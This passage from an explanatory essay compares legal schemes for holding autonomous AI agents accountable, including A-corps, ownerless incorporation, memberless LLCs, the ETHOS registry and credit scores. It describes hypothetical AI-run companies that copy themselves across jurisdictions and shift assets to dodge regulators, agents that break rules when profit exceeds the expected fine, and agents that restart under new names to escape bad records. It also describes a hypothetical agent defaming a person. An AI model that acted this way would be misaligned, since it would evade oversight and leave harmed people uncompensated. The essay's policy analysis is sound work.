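Arbel and colleagues think thin identity is necessary but not sufficient. An owner may be abroad, bankrupt or dead, and even a careful owner cannot supervise every decision an agent makes. They compare relying on owners alone to a legal system in which, if a Walmart employee went on a killing spree, only Walmart could be liable and never the employee.

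One proposal is the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued. Its owner would give a master key to an AI manager, which could then issue limited permissions to other AIs, such as permission to spend up to $100. Banks and other businesses would check these permissions against a public registry. Anything an AI did with the company's credentials would count as the company's act, so the company could not escape liability by blaming an AI that disobeyed.

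The A-corp is also meant to produce thick identity without requiring anyone to decide where one AI ends and another begins. AIs need money and computing power to achieve their goals. A manager that gives broad permissions to AIs with different goals risks losing both, and badly managed companies will eventually run out of resources. Arbel and colleagues expect the companies that survive to pursue consistent goals and to obey the law when breaking it would mean losing assets.

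The threat of damages could plausibly restrain an AI with long-term plans and plenty to lose, but it would do little to restrain one that has nearly finished its task or whose company is almost bankrupt.

Magpie would fit the scheme badly. An A-corp would have to disclose its human owners, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record. If Magpie's tokens were shares in the company, every trade would have to be recorded publicly with the new owner's name. Alternatively, a few named people could own the company and treat token votes as advice. Clara would then know whom to sue, but the token holders would no longer control Magpie.

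Arbel and colleagues call A-corps the opposite of systems designed for anonymity and see no need to put them on a blockchain. But they cite the DAO laws of Wyoming and Tennessee as evidence that legislators already accept digital governance in place of human managers.

By default, A-corp owners would have limited liability, partly to encourage people to register. A court could still make an owner pay personally if the owner had underfunded the company or used it to hide fraud. But voluntary registration would not protect strangers like Clara, who never chose to deal with Magpie. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to eventually require A-corps for AIs that act in public, and to make businesses check their credentials. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm.

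Magpie's host and marketplace would then have a strong reason to refuse to serve it. A collector who bought directly from Magpie's smart contract would be harder to police, especially if both sides wanted to keep the sale secret.

### Incorporating an agent that nobody owns

*Charter of the AI Forest*, a forthcoming article by Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and colleagues, covers agents whose owners never come forward. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), the article sorts agents by how dangerous and how domesticated they are, from the Pomeranian, which is fairly safe and has an owner, to the wolf, which is wild and dangerous. The scheme is based on medieval English law, which sorted canines in the same way and had a remedy for each kind.

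An agent with a known principal would wear a "digital collar", an identification system that shows what the agent can do and who is responsible for it. An agent with no known principal could become a corporation. It would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network, so that anyone it harmed could claim compensation. Boddy and colleagues think some ownerless agents would choose to incorporate to get access.

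An insurance requirement would work only if someone could deny access to uninsured agents, because an agent that could get online anyway would have little reason to buy insurance. Hosts and internet providers would have to distinguish AI agents from people and ordinary software. A large cloud company might manage this for programs on its own machines, but it would be much harder to detect a copy of Magpie on a home computer using the household's internet connection.

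Magpie might also struggle to find an insurer. An insurer would want to know who could change Magpie's software, and might refuse to cover generative AI at all. Holding assets instead would be simpler, but Magpie's wallet could be full at registration and empty by the time Clara won her case. The money would have to be kept where Magpie's own key could not move it, such as with a custodian who paid out on a court's order.

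The deposit may also be too small to cover every judgment. If Magpie had to lock up $200,000, it could pay one judgment of $150,000 in full, but if four people each won $150,000, they would get $50,000 each.

Giving a company to an AI that nobody owns is more controversial than letting AIs run a company for human owners. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) take a pragmatic view of personhood. In their view, accountability may require giving an AI a bundle of obligations, whether or not it is conscious. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, finds that neither practical nor moral reasons are yet sufficient for making AIs legal persons.

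*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the law can punish a corporation because this affects the humans who control it, but an AI has no body to imprison. A locked deposit partly answers this objection because it can compensate victims even if the agent cannot suffer. It does not replace prison when an agent causes harm that money cannot repair.

### Companies without members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in the 2010s that an AI might be able to control a company under existing American law. His method uses an LLC:

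1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. They write an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. They transfer the program, and any money it needs, to the company.
4. They resign, leaving a company that has no members and follows the program's decisions.

A widely used model law dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule. He also suggested that two companies could own each other, so each would have a member but no person would own either. Judges might reject both methods, because legislators probably did not intend to allow companies that nobody owns.

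If a memberless company ran Magpie, Clara would at least have a named defendant. But she could collect only what the company still had, and the law that Bayern's method relies on does not require the company to keep a reserve. The person who set up the company might still be liable for their own carelessness, but Clara would have to find them.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took Bayern's idea as a warning. According to Arbel and colleagues, LoPucki wanted to ban algorithms from running businesses because he expected such businesses to be useful mostly for crime. He also feared that they would move to whichever country regulated them least. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes a passage on how easily these businesses could copy themselves. In some places, someone could form a company in an hour for $70. If copies existed in three countries, a court that closed one and seized the assets of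 another would not affect the third.

Governments have not gone as far as Bayern's argument would allow. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* says current American law requires corporate managers to be natural persons, and favours changing this. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in June 2026, but the bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). That promoter would be valuable to Clara and would have good reason to supervise the AI closely.

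### Can an AI-run company copy itself out of trouble?

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, develop the copying objection in a paper. They call companies run by AI "M-corps", short for machine corporations. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes their scenario, in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the EU. When regulators pursue one, the group files court challenges and moves its assets to existing and newly created sister companies.

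Hoel and Aguirre argue that an M-corp will break a rule whenever it expects the profit to exceed the fine. Suppose breaking a rule earns $1 million and carries a 20% chance of a $6 million fine. The expected fine is $1.2 million, which should deter the company. But if the company keeps only $100,000 where a court can seize it, its expected loss falls to $20,000. A human manager could do the same calculation but would also have to consider the risk of prison.

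*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) is less concerned about AI-run companies because states can dissolve any corporation they create. But dissolving a company does not delete the software that runs it, and one state cannot dissolve a company that another state created.

Arbel and colleagues offer a better reply, which is that an AI that copies itself must give the copy money and computing power, leaving less for the original. A copy without a registered company would also struggle to find sellers willing to deal with it. Registration fees and capital requirements would discourage an AI from creating companies endlessly. At LoPucki's price of $70, a thousand companies would cost $70,000. If each also had to hold $50,000 in capital, they would need another $50 million in total.

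An AI whose goal is to achieve something itself competes with its copies for resources, but one whose goal is only the result loses nothing by giving money to a copy with the same goal. Arbel and colleagues say their scheme can handle both kinds of AI, as long as the copies stay within the same A-corp. That condition fails in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, where the copies are spread across thousands of companies.

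The objection is therefore more serious for ownerless companies than for A-corps. If a thousand A-corps belonged to the same person, the registry would show it, and a court could consider whether that person had used them to evade debts. A thousand companies created under Boddy and colleagues' scheme would have no human owner, so their registrar would need another way to recognise that they belonged together, such as checking for shared funding or software.

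Hoel and Aguirre would require every company to have at least one identifiable human who actually controls it and is responsible for what it does. They would also give each AI agent an identifier, like a licence plate, tied to a human supervisor, and have banks refuse M-corps. State laws against AI personhood would not be enough, because an M-corp is an ordinary company run by software.

Arbel and colleagues have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human. Magpie's token holders could pay someone $500 a month to sign forms while they continued to make the decisions. Regulators would have to show that this person lacked real control, which could be as hard as finding out who had it. It is also unclear how far a country could restrict companies formed elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues would rely on those companies' need for things like computing power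 and access to American customers.

### A registry governed by a DAO

Chaffer, Goldston and colleagues (2024) propose using DAOs to oversee AI agents. Their framework, ETHOS, is a global blockchain registry that sorts agents into four levels of risk. Personal assistants could certify themselves, while medical or judicial agents would face audits and continuous monitoring. ETHOS would ban agents at the highest level, which includes those for warfare and mass surveillance.

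Developers, regulators, auditors and ethicists would vote on the rules and on whether to approve high-risk agents. Services called *oracles* would give the registry information from outside the blockchain, such as performance records and complaints. An agent that met the standards would receive a certificate in the form of a token it could not sell. If it later broke the rules, a smart contract could revoke the certificate or impose a penalty. Chaffer and colleagues also propose legal entities for AIs, with limited liability and insurance.

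A smart contract can take a deposit it already holds, but it cannot seize money from a wallet whose key it does not have. It also cannot determine whether Clara takes bribes. Somebody would have to investigate and report the findings to the oracle, and Magpie might dispute them. The registry would then need something like a court, with rules about evidence and appeals.

Magpie would have little reason to register unless hosts or customers demanded a certificate. Even if it did, it might be classed as a minimal-risk recreational agent and so certify itself. The registry's DAO would also need protection from the low turnout and concentrated power that affect other DAOs. If votes were allocated by token holdings, the owners of risky agents could buy influence over the rules.

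There is no public sign that anyone has put ETHOS into practice. Two of its authors list Gemach DAO among their affiliations, so they have a stake in the future of DAOs. ERC-8004, the draft Ethereum standard for registries of agents' identities and reputations, partly overlaps with ETHOS but lacks its insured legal entities and approval by vote.

### Credit for good behaviour

Lopez, who devised the hypothetical runaway agent Lucy, thinks ANS can help when an agent has an owner but not when it has none. Lopez rejects both destroying all ownerless agents and waiting until scientists know whether they are conscious, and instead favours a credit system for AIs.

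Credit could give Magpie a reason to behave well without anyone identifying its owners. Hosts and customers would offer better terms to agents that paid their bills and settled complaints. The ANS draft similarly allows separate services to score agents on their transactions and disputes. The score would be tied to the agent's domain name, so an agent could keep its reputation when it updated its software.

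But an agent with a bad record could start again under a new name. To prevent this, hosts would have to distrust newcomers, for example by requiring a $5,000 deposit, refundable after a year without complaints. A new identity would then require at least $5,000 and time to rebuild trust. That might discourage a small fraud, but not one that would earn $1 million.

Credit scores also do not compensate anyone. Magpie might pay every supplier on time and still defame Clara, and its score would fall only if the system counted complaints from people who were not its customers. Competitors could then invent complaints, so someone would have to check them.

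Lopez's AI Rights Institute has an interest in arrangements that let AIs take part in the economy. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) lists the institute among groups that have promoted ideas similar to Milei's non-human corporations. Brakel's article appears on the website of the Future of Life Institute, where Aguirre works, so neither side of this debate is neutral. However, a credit system does not require AIs to have rights, because a host can refuse a customer with a bad record without deciding whether the customer is a person.

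### Who would have a reason to disown an agent?

A scheme that gives ownerless agents a legal place could encourage people to abandon agents they own. Suppose Ravi has $1 million in savings and carelessly releases an agent that causes $2 million of harm. If the victims can identify him, he could lose everything. If he releases the agent anonymously and the agent incorporates with $200,000 of insurance, the victims may receive only the $200,000.

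| Proposal | Who enforces it | Why an ownerless agent might comply | Who pays victims | Does it reward disowning an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service | People who deal with the agent | To win customers who check | Nobody | Slightly, since a named owner is easier to sue |
| A-corp | Registry, banks and hosts | It cannot, because it needs a human owner | The company, and sometimes its owner | Not if businesses refuse unregistered agents |
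| Boddy and colleagues' scheme | Whoever controls network access | To get online | The agent's company or its insurer | Yes, if the required cover is small |
| Memberless LLC | Courts | To own property and sign contracts | The company, while it has money | Yes |
| ETHOS | A DAO and its smart contracts | To get a certificate | An insurer, if there is one | Yes, if the owner's liability ends |
| Credit system | Hosts and customers | To get better terms | Nobody | Slightly, if anonymous agents can earn good scores |

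The law could reduce Ravi's incentive to abandon the agent by keeping him liable until another accountable person took it over. It could also require ownerless agents to carry more insurance than agents with a known owner. Markovic notes that since January 2026, California has barred people who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm on its own. This rule makes abandoning the agent less useful to Ravi, but he could still avoid liability if nobody found him, so it also gives him more reason to stay anonymous.

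ANS, credit systems and ETHOS's registry could operate without new laws, but only among people who chose to use them. Bayern's LLC might not need new laws either, if a court accepted his argument. The A-corp, the ownerless corporation proposed by Boddy and colleagues, and ETHOS's legal entities would probably need legislation, as would any rule that forced hosts to reject agents without credentials or insurance.

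Without waiting for legislators, a marketplace such as SuperRare could require anonymous agents to leave part of their sales revenue with it for six months, and pay successful claims from those funds. Clara could then recover some money from Magpie without learning who ran it, if Magpie sold its work there and she made her claim in time.
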